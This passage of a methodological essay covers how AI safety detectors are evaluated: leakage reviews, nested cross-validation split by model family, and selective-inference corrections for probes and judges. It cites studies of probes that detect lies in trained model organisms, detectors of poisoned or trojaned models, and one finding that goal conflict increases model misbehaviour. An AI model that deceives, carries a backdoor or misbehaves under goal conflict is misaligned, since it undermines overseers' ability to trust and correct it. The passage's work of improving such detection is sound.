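Computer security is a closer comparison because its researchers also build detectors for rare, hostile behaviour. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers on subjects such as malware and network intrusion. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disputes. One of the ten errors they looked for was biased parameter selection, or tuning settings or calibrating thresholds on the test data.

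*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that this error was fully present in three of the 30 papers (10%). Even if the 30 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from 2% to 27%. Arp and colleagues also say that every error on their list affected at least 17% of the papers, so this one must have affected at least five, including partial cases.

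A broader error, data snooping, was at least partly present in 73% of the same papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan's list uses this figure. Data snooping includes some circular choices that the narrower category may miss, such as selecting features on the test data, but also unrelated mistakes, such as training a malware detector on samples newer than those it is tested on. The rate of circular analysis in these 30 papers could therefore be from about 10% to 73%, depending on how many of the snooping cases involved a choice made on test data.

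In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) similarly reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fourteen concerned the safety of generative AI. Reviewers judged leakage to be present in 15 of the 72 papers, partly present in 5 and likely in 27, or 65% in total.

This figure mostly concerns whether a language model saw the test data during its original training. Reviewers usually chose "likely" because a developer had not disclosed the training data. Evertz and colleagues then tested seven models on a prominent collection of software vulnerabilities that could plausibly have leaked into their training data. They took 100 notes describing code changes and 100 pieces of code and gave each model the first half of each item. No model could complete any of them. The "likely" cases may therefore include many papers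 with no leakage.

The same review would miss a judge whose instructions were tuned on the test transcripts, because it counts leakage only when test information reaches a model's training data. Evertz and colleagues also list using one fixed prompt for every model as an error. They advise researchers to optimise prompts for each model and task, but don't say that this requires separate data. A team that optimised prompts on its only test set would correct the fixed-prompt error but introduce circular analysis.

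Their count of papers with unchecked labels is more useful. In 15 of the 72 papers, researchers relied at least partly, or probably relied, on labels from a language model without validating them. This shows how often the language model's mistakes could enter the results, but not how often the detector being tested made the same mistakes.

### Reviews of benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, according to a summary of the review. For the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a model's lead exceeds chance, even before allowing for selection. This figure doesn't show how many analyses were circular, though, because a comparison on untouched data is unbiased even without a statistical test.

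Reviews of safety benchmarks are closer to the subject, but they don't count circular analyses. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks and finds that 81% evaluate only risks that researchers had defined in advance, such as known types of jailbreak. The figure doesn't measure how many teams had also tuned their detectors on the same risks, which would make a broad claim circular.

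### Why selection is hard to see

Papers usually leave out the detectors that researchers tried and rejected. Much of the selection is informal, and a researcher who rewords a judge's instructions after reading its errors may not think of this as tuning. Researchers also usually test their own detectors, and a higher score is easier to publish, so they have little reason to reconstruct how they chose the detector.

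Even a detailed description of how a detector was tuned can leave unclear whether it was tuned on the test data. An appendix to *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) lists the settings tried for each method and the values chosen. For one baseline on one model, the ranges allow 40 combinations. The sentence "Selection is performed by AUROC" doesn't specify whether the AUROC was computed on validation or test data. This is not evidence of circularity, but a reviewer would have to look elsewhere to find out which data was used.

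Reading a paper is sometimes not enough to detect leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found leakage in four, all of which had reported that complex models beat an older statistical method. They found the errors only when they checked the code and data. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not substantially outperform the older method.

Researchers who disclose circular analysis are at a disadvantage to those who don't mention it. Suppose 100 papers report a detector's score, and in 40 of them the researchers used the test data to choose the detector. Ten of those 40 papers disclose this, and 30 of the other 60 describe a proper split. The remaining 60 papers don't say how the detector was chosen. A reviewer who assumes those 60 used a proper split will report a rate of 10%, and one who excludes them will report 25%. From the text alone,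 a reviewer can establish only that the rate is between 10% and 70%.

The ten teams that disclosed their choice also look worse than the 30 that made the same choice but did not disclose it. Natarajan and colleagues labelled their best-case scores as an oracle, and Cooney and colleagues published the results for all three wordings of their follow-up question. Without these disclosures, critics could not have identified the inflation in either study or estimated its size.

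Papers rarely seem to disclose their errors. Arp and colleagues found some discussion in the text for 22% of the errors they identified, and Evertz and colleagues found it for 15.7%. These rates cover every type of error on their lists, but only cases that reviewers could detect.

### A count that would settle the matter

A proper count would start with a list of every paper and developer's report from a fixed period that gives a score for a probe, judge or red-team classifier. The list needs developers' reports because developers publish many safety evaluations outside conferences. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018, and reviewers could begin by tracing the papers that use them. They would then draw a random sample from the list. A sample of 100 papers would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 18 for the 30 papers in the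 security study.

For each paper, coders would record the main score and the claim it supports, because an overlap that is harmless for a narrow claim can make a broad one circular. They would then ask whether the test was independent of every choice at each of the four levels: examples, scenarios, models and the source of labels. Each answer would be "clean", "circular" or "undeterminable". The questions should mention choices that researchers easily forget, such as the random seed, the wording of the judge's prompt and the subset of the benchmark. Lists of questionable practices in machine learning are a good source of such questions, although they show only that an error is possible.

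Two coders should work independently, because these judgements are difficult. Reviewers in the study by Evertz and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.28 for leakage, compared with 0.72 for unchecked labels. Arp and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.83 on a similar scale. They refined their definitions twice during the review, and each time had every paper already reviewed reassessed.

The undeterminable papers need a second stage, in which the coders take a random sample and obtain the code or question the researchers. In the example above, they could sample 20 of the 60 undeterminable papers. They would find about 10 circular cases, which implies about 30 among all 60 and brings the estimate to the correct 40%. The range would shrink from 10%–70% to about 26%–54%. This works only if most researchers cooperate. Vul and colleagues got replies about nearly all the brain imaging articles they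 asked about, but Arp and colleagues got replies about only 13 of the 30 papers they reviewed.

Coders should also record the size of the test and the number of options compared. Otherwise they would count Cooney and colleagues' choice among three wordings, which was nearly harmless, the same as a search that added 0.1 to the score.

The table applies the sheet to one claim from each of four studies. Each study illustrates a different pattern, so the four are not a representative sample, and the number of circular entries is not evidence of how common circular analysis is in the field.

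| Study and claim | Examples | Scenarios | Models | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues: scores on round 4's holdout models show that detectors find trojans in general | Clean | Circular | Clean | Clean |
| Mishra and colleagues: a change of style costs probes 0.095 of AUROC | Circular | Circular | Clean | Clean |
| Cooney and colleagues: a judge detects the lies of trained model organisms | Clean | Clean | Clean | Circular |
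| Järviniemi and colleagues: goal conflict increases misbehaviour in their 11 environments | Clean | Clean | Clean | Undeterminable |

Reese and colleagues don't make the claim in the first row, and their own tests on other rounds count against it. If the claim covered only trojans made with the round 4 recipe, nothing in that row would be circular. Both circular entries for Mishra and colleagues come from using test questions in each new style to choose the layer, so they should count as one error. The problem for Cooney and colleagues is that they confirmed the lies by reading the same reasoning that the judge read.

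The last row is the hardest to code. Järviniemi and colleagues don't report in their main text how often their judges agreed with people on fresh runs. If the judges were more likely to label a transcript as misbehaviour when it mentioned a conflict, they would exaggerate the effect of goal conflict. The researchers have released the transcripts, so coders could check for this by labelling a random sample. The entry for scenarios is "clean" because the researchers tested their revisions on random settings, but the draws were uneven, so a stricter coder could reasonably mark it "circular".

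## Nested cross-validation and splits by model

A team with transcripts from only eight model families has barely enough for separate validation and test sets. If it keeps two families for validation and two for testing, only four remain for training, and the final score depends on two. Cross-validation makes better use of the data by holding out each family in turn for testing. However, the score is too high if the team also uses the held-out results to choose a layer or threshold. Nested cross-validation corrects this by repeating all the tuning each time a family is held out, using only the remaining families.

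### The two procedures

Ordinary cross-validation tests one fixed training method:

1. Divide the data into K parts, called folds.
2. Train a detector on all the folds except one.
3. Score it on the remaining fold.
4. Repeat for every fold and average the K scores.

The team then uses all the data to train the detector it will use. Strictly speaking, the average score describes the training method rather than that detector. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population than the error of the model trained on the available data.

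If a team runs these steps for 20 settings and reports the highest average, every fold has helped to choose the detector that it scores. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, call this flat cross-validation. The nested version adds an outer loop:

1. Set aside one outer fold.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data for every setting, and pick the setting with the best average.
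3. Train a detector with that setting on all the remaining data.
4. Score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

Tuning may select different settings in different outer folds. This is acceptable because the average score across those folds estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. To get a detector to deploy, the team runs the tuning once more on all the data. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces nested cross-validation to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1974.

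### What happens when choices stay outside the folds

Cancer researchers met this problem early because they had thousands of gene measurements and few patients. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) reanalysed 62 samples of colon tissue with 2,000 genes each. When three genes were chosen using all the samples and only the classifier was cross-validated, the error was 6.5%. When the gene selection was repeated inside each training portion, the error was about 15%, even when the classifier used more genes. On a leukaemia dataset, the same change raised the error from zero to about 5%.

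They also shuffled the colon labels, so that the genes carried no information. When they chose 128 genes using all the samples, the cross-validated error was still close to zero. When they selected the genes inside the folds, the error was 40% to 45%, about the same as guessing. A team makes the same mistake if it uses all its transcripts to find the activation features that best separate lies from honest answers, then cross-validates only the probe built on those features.

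Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed that tuning alone can make a classifier's estimated error much too low. They simulated datasets of 40 samples with 6,000 random features and labels unrelated to the features. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the cross-validation error of the best setting. This error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other, although the true error was 50%.

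Nested cross-validation estimated the first classifier's error at 54.2%, about four points above the true error of 50% that every classifier has on random data. Varma and Simon attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but training size doesn't change the true error on random data. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from two equal classes leaves 19 against 20. This biases the classifier towards the larger class, while the removed sample belongs to the smaller one. Safety teams can avoid this effect by keeping equal numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts in every fold.

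The bias is smaller with more data and fewer settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared tuning once on all the data with tuning inside each fold on 13 standard benchmarks. Tuning on all the data lowered the estimated error on every benchmark, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, even though the classifier had only two settings. Many of these gaps were as large as the usual differences between competing methods.

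Tuning can also make the detector itself worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small datasets and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. That error kept falling, but the true error stopped falling after 30 to 40 steps and then rose. In another experiment, they gave a classifier a separate setting for each input. The score used for tuning improved on all 13 benchmarks, but the test error rose on nine of them, in one case from 4.4% to 8.6%. Nested cross-validation would measure such a loss accurately, but to prevent it, a team has to search fewer settings or get more data.

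In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) made one deliberate error at a time on 2,047 datasets, mostly tables with a few thousand rows. Choosing a model by its test score raised AUROC by 0.040 on average, while fitting the scaling of the inputs to all the data changed it by at most 0.005. Roth leaves open whether the same holds for text or for grouped data. A team should still fit the scaling inside the folds, since this takes no extra effort, but it should take more care over how it chooses the layer or prompt.

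### Choosing what to hold out

Nested cross-validation keeps tuning separate from the test data, but it doesn't ensure that the test data come from new models. If a random split puts transcripts from one model on both sides, nested cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of how well the detector works on familiar models. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise holding out whole units of whatever will be new when the detector is used. They warn that repeating a random split many times can make a score look stable without making it relevant, because every repetition contains the same overlap.

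A split that is too narrow can greatly inflate a detector's score. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) tests the detection of malicious changes in computer chip designs, using five families of related circuits. Its measure is F1, which combines the share of malicious components caught with the share of alarms that are correct. One detector scored 0.914 when the split mixed parts of all the circuits, 0.636 when one circuit was held out but variants of it remained in the training data, and 0.460 when a whole family was held out.

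If a team fine-tunes 20 model organisms from one base model and holds them out one at a time, the detector is still tuned on 19 close relatives of each test model. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a method for finding poisoned training tasks, has results for 108 poisoned models in each of two families. The second family is a fair test because the study kept the same scoring rules and threshold, but the 216 models provide only two cases for a claim about new families. Cooney and colleagues built all 13 of their organisms from Qwen models, so they can't be split by family.

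Grouping by a combination of features can leave a similar gap. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) uses nested cross-validation and holds out whole model-task pairs. One part of the study has 20 pairs, from four models and five tasks, so each of the five folds holds out about four pairs. Each model appears in five pairs, so some of its runs normally remain in training. The score therefore measures performance on new pairs, not on new models.

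A claim about both new models and new scenarios needs a stricter split. Suppose a team has eight model families and five types of scenario, which makes 40 combinations. To test on one combination, the team must remove from training every combination that shares its family or its scenario. That leaves 28 for training and 11 unused in that round. Teams that can't spare so much data can run two separate tests, one by family and one by scenario, and limit their claims to new families and new scenarios separately.

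The inner folds should follow the same grouping as the outer ones. If a team holds out whole model families in the outer loop but splits transcripts at random in the inner loop, the tuning favours settings that work on familiar families. The final score is still accurate, but the detector is worse than it could have been.

A split by scenario sometimes needs no new training. Natarajan and colleagues trained their candidate probes on data separate from their ten test datasets, so they could use their existing scores to pick the probe with the best average on nine datasets, record its score on the tenth, and repeat this with each dataset held out in turn. This would estimate how much choosing a probe this way helps on a scenario with no labelled examples.

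### A worked example

Suppose a team has 1,000 transcripts, half of them deceptive, from each of eight model families, A to H. Activations from different models usually differ in size and meaning, so a probe trained on one model's activations can't be applied directly to another's. Instead, the team runs every transcript through a single reader model and trains its probes on that model's activations. This loses any signal that exists only inside the original models. The team compares 20 settings, each combining one of five layers with one of four penalties on large weights.

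1. The team sets aside family A.
2. For each setting, it trains seven probes, leaving out one of families B to H each time, and scores each probe on the family it did not see. This takes 140 fits.
3. It picks the setting with the highest average AUROC over the seven.
4. It collects the scores which that setting gave to honest transcripts from unseen families, and sets the threshold so that 1% of them would raise an alarm.
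5. It trains one probe with the chosen setting on all of B to H, takes the scaling from the same seven families, and tests the probe on A.
6. It repeats these steps with each of the other families set aside.

With K_o outer folds, K_i inner folds and S settings, the number of fits is

K_o × (K_i × S + 1) = 8 × (7 × 20 + 1) = 1,128

At two seconds a fit, this takes less than 40 minutes. Half of the inner fits are duplicates, because leaving out family A and then B gives the same training data as leaving out B and then A. Storing the results reduces the total to 568 fits. Choosing the final detector on all eight families takes at most another 161 fits.

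The threshold in step 4 must come from families that the probe did not see, because a probe's scores on its own training data don't reliably predict its scores on new data. The team should also report the false positive rate on family A instead of assuming that it is 1%. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does both, setting each threshold on the training folds and reporting the false positive rate on the held-out fold.

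A company may be able to recalibrate its detector for each new model before using it. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a detector for attacks on language models, worked on unfamiliar types of attack but needed a threshold calibrated for each target model. Evaluators can recalibrate a detector for a test if they use harmless transcripts from the held-out family, keep them separate from the test transcripts, and state that the score assumes calibration. The same conditions apply to scaling. Evaluators must not use anything from the held-out family that a user would lack, such as labelled lies.

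Many teams train a new probe for every model, as Goyal and colleagues did for four models. They can hold out a family when choosing the settings, then train and test a probe on separate transcripts from that family. In the example, this needs only 160 fits, one per setting for each of the eight families, because the team can then choose settings by comparing average scores. The settings have to carry over between models, so the team might express a layer as a fraction of the model's depth. The result supports the narrower claim that the method works on a new family once labelled transcripts from it are available.

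A probe trained on one model family can also detect lies in another. Nyoma converted activations to a common format, called relative codes, and trained on one family at a time. AUROC on another family ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 across the six pairings and averaged 0.933. All the lies in that test used one role-play template, so it did not measure transfer to new scenarios.

### Why 8,000 transcripts can count as 79

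Transcripts from one model share its training and habits of phrasing, so a detector that misses one of its lies will probably miss others. Let M be the number of models, m the number of transcripts from each, and ρ the correlation between the detector's results on two transcripts from the same model. For an average across models, the effective sample size is

M × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 8 models, 1,000 transcripts from each, and a correlation of 0.1 between transcripts from the same model, the effective sample size is 8,000 / 100.9, or about 79. The average is only about as precise as an average over 79 transcripts, each from a different model.

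For a detector with an average accuracy of 80%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which is plausible for the detectors described so far. If the team treats its 8,000 transcripts as independent, it will report a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The correct margin is about 9 points, or 11 once the team accounts for estimating the variation from only eight models.

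Collecting more transcripts from the same models barely increases the effective sample size. It is 73 with 100 transcripts per model and can't exceed M/ρ, or 80, however many are collected. Doubling the number of models to 16, with 1,000 transcripts each, doubles the effective sample size to 159. A team with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on more model families.

The figure of 79 describes precision and is not a count of models. For a claim about new people, Baygin and colleagues would treat 600 recordings of brain activity from 30 people as 30 independent units. By the same rule, the team in the example has eight units, one per model family. It should compute an AUROC within each family and report all eight values, because an average can hide a family on which the detector fails completely. It should base its interval on the spread between the eight values.

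### Objections and limits

Wainer and Cawley question whether nesting is worth the computation. They compared flat and nested cross-validation on 115 datasets, using each to choose among 12 types of classifier. The two procedures led to the same choice 62% of the time, and 71% when the choice was among the three strongest types. When the choices differed, the gap in accuracy on new data was usually too small to matter in practice.

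Gavin Cawley co-wrote both this study and the 2010 warning about biased scores, and the two are consistent. Flat cross-validation inflates every candidate's score, but if it inflates them all by similar amounts, the best candidate still ranks first. A team can therefore often use flat cross-validation to pick a detector, but not to publish the detector's accuracy unless it then tests the detector on untouched data.

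Wainer and Cawley say they are less confident in flat cross-validation for picking a classifier when the candidates differ greatly in flexibility. None of the 12 classifiers they tested had more than three settings to tune. Even among these, the classifier with the most settings had the best average rank under flat cross-validation but only the third best under nested. A flat comparison between a probe with two settings and a judge whose prompt went through 50 versions would probably favour the judge in the same way.

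Nesting also changes little when a team compares a few similar options on plenty of data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probes language models for signs that an answer is correct, reports that nested and ordinary cross-validation differed by 0.005 in AUROC on one model. On another, the ordinary score was 0.026 lower than the nested one. The paper concludes that tuning did not inflate its results, but its ordinary scores used one fixed number of dimensions instead of the best of the ten it searched. The comparison therefore omits most of the selection it was meant to test.

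A different objection concerns the margin of error. Cross-validation intervals can be far too narrow even when nobody has tuned anything, because each example serves in both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. For n examples in K folds, Bates and colleagues give the variance of the average error as

a₁/n + (n/K − 1) × a₂/n + (n − n/K) × a₃/n

where a₁ is the variance of a single error, a₂ the covariance of two errors in the same fold and a₃ the covariance of two errors in different folds. The usual interval keeps only the first term. In a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Roth found a similar problem on real data, where the common way of computing 95% intervals from the folds produced intervals that contained the true value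 only 55% of the time.

Bates and colleagues propose a remedy that they also call nested cross-validation, but it estimates how wide the interval should be and doesn't tune anything. It repeatedly compares a cross-validation estimate with the error on a fold that the estimate did not use, and calculates the width from the gaps between them. Eight families give few such gaps, and any two outer folds share six of their seven training families, so any interval in the worked example will be approximate.

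Nested cross-validation can't correct wrong labels, since a judge that mislabels transcripts will make the same mistakes in the outer folds as in the inner ones. It also can't make a sample of eight model families representative. If all eight are open models that lie only when a prompt tells them to, the score is weak evidence about a closed model that learned to lie in training. Families from different developers may also be less independent than they appear, since developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

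Nested cross-validation protects only against choices the team repeats inside the loop. A program that rewrites a judge's prompt can be rerun from scratch on each training portion, but a researcher who has read the judge's errors on all eight model families can't forget them. After that, only a new family gives a clean test. Reporting the design with the best outer score out of ten also adds a selection step outside the loop.

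## Selective inference and other corrections after selection

A team that has already picked the best of 16 probes by test score may have no new data and no way to repeat the choice inside a cross-validation loop. Selective inference provides tests and intervals that stay valid when the same data were used to choose the option being tested. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, define the aim as controlling the false positive rate among the tests that researchers actually run. In their example, scientists measure many effects and test only those whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. Among the tested effects that are really zero, the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors gives a false positive in 16% of tests instead of 5%. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

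Suppose the team tested its probes on 100 honest and 100 deceptive transcripts and wants to show that the winner beats a keyword filter with a known AUROC of 0.70. Each probe's z-score is its AUROC minus 0.70, divided by the standard error of 0.037. The winner has a z-score of 2.4 (an AUROC of 0.789), and the runner-up has 2.1 (0.778). If the team had tested only the winning probe, the one-sided p-value would be 1 − Φ(2.4), or 0.008, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. That p-value is too small here because the team picked the winner from 16 probes.

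### Splitting the data

The simplest correction is to make the selection on one part of the data and run an ordinary test on the rest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, a 2026 study of features inside small language models, used 60% of its 1,200 text sequences to train the tool that extracts the features, 20% to select features and the last 20% to test them. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out in *Inference conditional on selection* that splitting works with any method of selection, including exploration that nobody could write down as a rule.

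Splitting the data reduces power. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.789, a test at the 5% level on all 200 transcripts would detect its lead over the filter 77% of the time. With half the transcripts, the standard error rises to about 0.052 and the power falls to 52%. The team also chooses the probe using only half the data, so it is more likely to pick a poor one.

Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, which can avoid some of this loss by testing the winner on all the data while adjusting for its selection on the first part. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, applied a version of this to 92 psychology studies and their replications. Carving found 47 significant effects, compared with 34 from the replications alone. Unlike plain splitting, however, carving requires a known selection rule.

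### Correcting for every candidate

The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. For the winning probe this gives 16 × 0.0082, or 0.13, which is not significant at the 5% level. The corrected 95% interval extends about 2.95 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so it runs from 0.68 to 0.90 instead of from 0.72 to 0.86. Statisticians call such intervals simultaneous, because all 16 contain their true values at once with at least 95% probability. The team can therefore pick any of the 16 probes for any reason, as long as it counts every probe it could have picked.

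Bonferroni is valid however strongly the scores are correlated, but it is too strict for probes that make similar errors. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, and none of the K probes beats the filter, the chance that the best one reaches z is at most

E[1 − Φ((z − √ρ × G) / √(1 − ρ))^K]

Here G is a standard normal variable representing the error that all the probes share, and E is the average over G. With 16 probes and a correlation of 0.85, the p-value is 0.035, so the winner becomes significant.

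A team can estimate the correlation by repeatedly resampling its transcripts and recomputing every probe's AUROC. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a similar formula for leaderboards and show that the estimated correlation depends on what they resample. For one model family, the correlation between scores was 0.46 when they resampled single questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in one of the two benchmarks. A team making claims about new models should therefore resample models as well as transcripts.

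Simultaneous intervals are reliable on average, but less so when the wrong candidate is selected. Neufeld and colleagues simulated selecting the best-scoring candidate when one was truly four standard errors better than the rest. Bonferroni intervals designed to be right 90% of the time contained the selected candidate's true value in 98% of all simulations, but in only 81% of those where an inferior candidate was selected. A team that picked an inferior probe would therefore also be more likely to overstate how good it is.

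### Conditional inference for the winner

Conditional inference aims for a guarantee that holds whichever candidate wins. Suppose the 16 z-scores are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. Let Z be the winner's score, μ its true mean and r the runner-up's score. With the other 15 scores held fixed, this probe wins exactly when Z is above r. Given that it won, Z follows only the part of its normal curve above r, rescaled so that the total probability is 1. This is a truncated normal distribution, and the probability of a score of at least z is

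P(Z ≥ z | Z > r) = (1 − Φ(z − μ)) / (1 − Φ(r − μ))

If the winner is only as good as the filter, μ is 0 and the p-value is

(1 − Φ(2.4)) / (1 − Φ(2.1)) = 0.0082 / 0.0179 = 0.46

Sood notes that this is just the smallest p-value divided by the second smallest.

The test is weak when the top two scores are close because this probe could win only by scoring above the runner-up's 2.1. A probe no better than the filter that scored above 2.1 would also score above 2.4 almost half the time, so the extra 0.3 is little evidence that the probe beats the filter. The winner would have needed to score 3.12 to reach a p-value of 0.05. If the runner-up had scored −1, however, a winner at 2.4 would have a p-value of 0.01. Bonferroni would still give 0.13, because it also corrects for the 15 poor probes that had little chance of winning. Sood shows that the conditional test can beat simultaneous methods in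 this way only when some candidates are truly worse than the benchmark.

The same formula gives a corrected estimate. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) uses the value of μ that makes the probability 0.5, so the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. For the winning probe this is 0.32, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.712 instead of 0.789. The 95% conditional interval runs from 0.33 to 0.85, so it includes values worse than chance. Its lower end depends on the shape of the normal curve about 12 standard errors from the centre, where the normal approximation for an AUROC from 200 transcripts can't be trusted.

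Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid interval, which is never wider than a slightly stricter simultaneous interval. If the team reserves a tenth of its 5% error allowance for the simultaneous interval, the lower end of the hybrid can't fall below about 0.66. In exchange, the hybrid's guarantee holds only on average, not for each possible winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes intervals that have a similar guarantee and shrink to the ordinary width when the winner is well ahead of the other candidates.

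Conditional inference also works for correlated scores. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013), by Lee and colleagues, derived truncated normal distributions for any choice that amounts to a set of linear inequalities between normal measurements. "Probe 7 scored higher than each of the others" is such a set. Andrews and colleagues use this result to find the truncation point for a winner. With equal correlations it is

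(r − ρz) / (1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.85, the truncation point falls from 2.1 to 0.4, and the p-value becomes 0.0082 / 0.3446, or 0.024. Error that the probes share doesn't affect which one scores best, so luck is a less plausible explanation for the win.

| Test of the winner | Independent scores | Correlation 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Bonferroni | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Simultaneous, using the correlation | 0.12 | 0.035 |
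| Conditional | 0.46 | 0.024 |

The conditional result is the most sensitive to an error in the correlation. If the true correlation were 0.70 instead of 0.85, the conditional p-value would be 0.10. A team with 200 transcripts may not be able to tell these two values apart, especially if the correlation also varies between pairs of probes.

*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids very wide intervals by adding randomness to the choice of probe. A team picks each probe with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where a small T makes the top scorer by far the most likely choice. Because the team knows these probabilities exactly, it can use all the data to test the probe it picked. In one simulation, standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as the randomised ones. The data don't have to be exactly normal, but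 the scores must behave like averages in large samples, as AUROC does. A team has to adopt the method before choosing a probe, so it can't correct the results for a probe already picked for its top score.

### Splitting a score by adding noise

A reader who has only a published table of scores can't split the transcripts, but can split the scores. *Data fission* (2021), by Leiner and colleagues, shows how to do this with simulated noise. Suppose a measured score X is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The reader draws a random number W from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance, and computes

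U = X + W and V = X − W

Both have mean μ and variance 2σ². Since W is independent of X, their covariance is

Cov(U, V) = Var(X) − Var(W) = σ² − σ² = 0

Normal variables built in this way are independent if their covariance is zero. The reader can therefore pick the probe with the highest U and run an ordinary test on its V. Doubling the variance reduces precision as much as discarding half the transcripts. Using X + cW and X − W/c instead leaves a share 1/(1 + c²) of the information for choosing the probe and the rest for testing it.

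Neufeld and colleagues call this data thinning when the two parts are independent, and data fission when they are dependent. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) extends thinning to other distributions, such as the Poisson for counts. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that thinning can't work for a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a judge labelled one transcript correctly. Evaluators can thin a judge's total number of correct labels, but this gives the same result as splitting the transcripts at random.

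The main difficulty is that the reader must know the variance, as *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) stresses. Suppose the published AUROCs come from pooled cross-validation and have a standard error 1.4 times what the Hanley–McNeil formula gives. If the reader uses the formula's variance for W, then U and V have a correlation of 0.32. Picking the best of 16 equally good, independent probes by U would still inflate the chosen probe's V by about 0.036, compared with 0.091 without any correction. If the probes' errors are correlated, the simulated noise must have the same correlations, which papers rarely report.

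The added noise can also change which probe wins, so two readers of the same table may test different probes. Redrawing the noise until a favourite probe wins adds another selection step.

### Bootstrap corrections

Bootstrap methods estimate selection inflation by repeating the choice on random resamples of the data. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) applies this to the best cross-validated score:

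1. Run ordinary cross-validation for every setting and save the scores that each one gives to the held-out transcripts.
2. Draw transcripts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set.
3. Pick the setting with the highest AUROC on this sample.
4. Measure that setting's AUROC on the transcripts missing from the sample, which are about 37% of the total.
5. Repeat many times and average the results from step 4.

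This requires no further training. For 20 settings and eight model families, it needs 160 fits, compared with 1,128 for nested cross-validation. If the claim is about new families, the team should resample whole families. Each sample would then leave out only two or three of the eight families on average, so the estimate would be rough.

*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009), by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, presents a method that needs even less computation. For each fold, it measures how far the setting with the best overall score falls short of the best setting on that fold, then subtracts the average shortfall from that overall score. The 2017 paper reports that its own method has less bias and variance.

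For leaderboards, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, draw samples of m tasks from the full set of N, with m smaller than N. They estimate the inflation of the top score as

√(m/N) × average(score of the sample's winner on the sample − its score on all N tasks)

Bootstrap samples as large as the full test would work poorly when several models are equally good. Chance gaps between the models' original scores would be about as large as the noise in each sample, so the bootstrap would partly treat those gaps as real. Smaller samples have more noise, which makes the gaps small by comparison, and the factor √(m/N) scales the result back to the full test. The method still works when models make similar errors.

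Xu and colleagues applied the method to 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. It lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is larger than 7 of the 13 gains by which new models took the lead in 2025. They also checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, it cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. Their proof covers averages of independent task scores, so it does not extend to AUROC or to transcripts from a few models.

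Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, correct scores after a search for better prompts. They freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a set of new test questions. They use one part of each split to set a weight for every prompt, and the other part to measure the weighted average score. With their main setting, two prompts that score 0.9 and 0.7 get weights of 55% and 45%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average and could be well below the score of the one prompt that a team deploys. A team that has new questions could test that prompt on them instead.

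### Choices that nobody recorded

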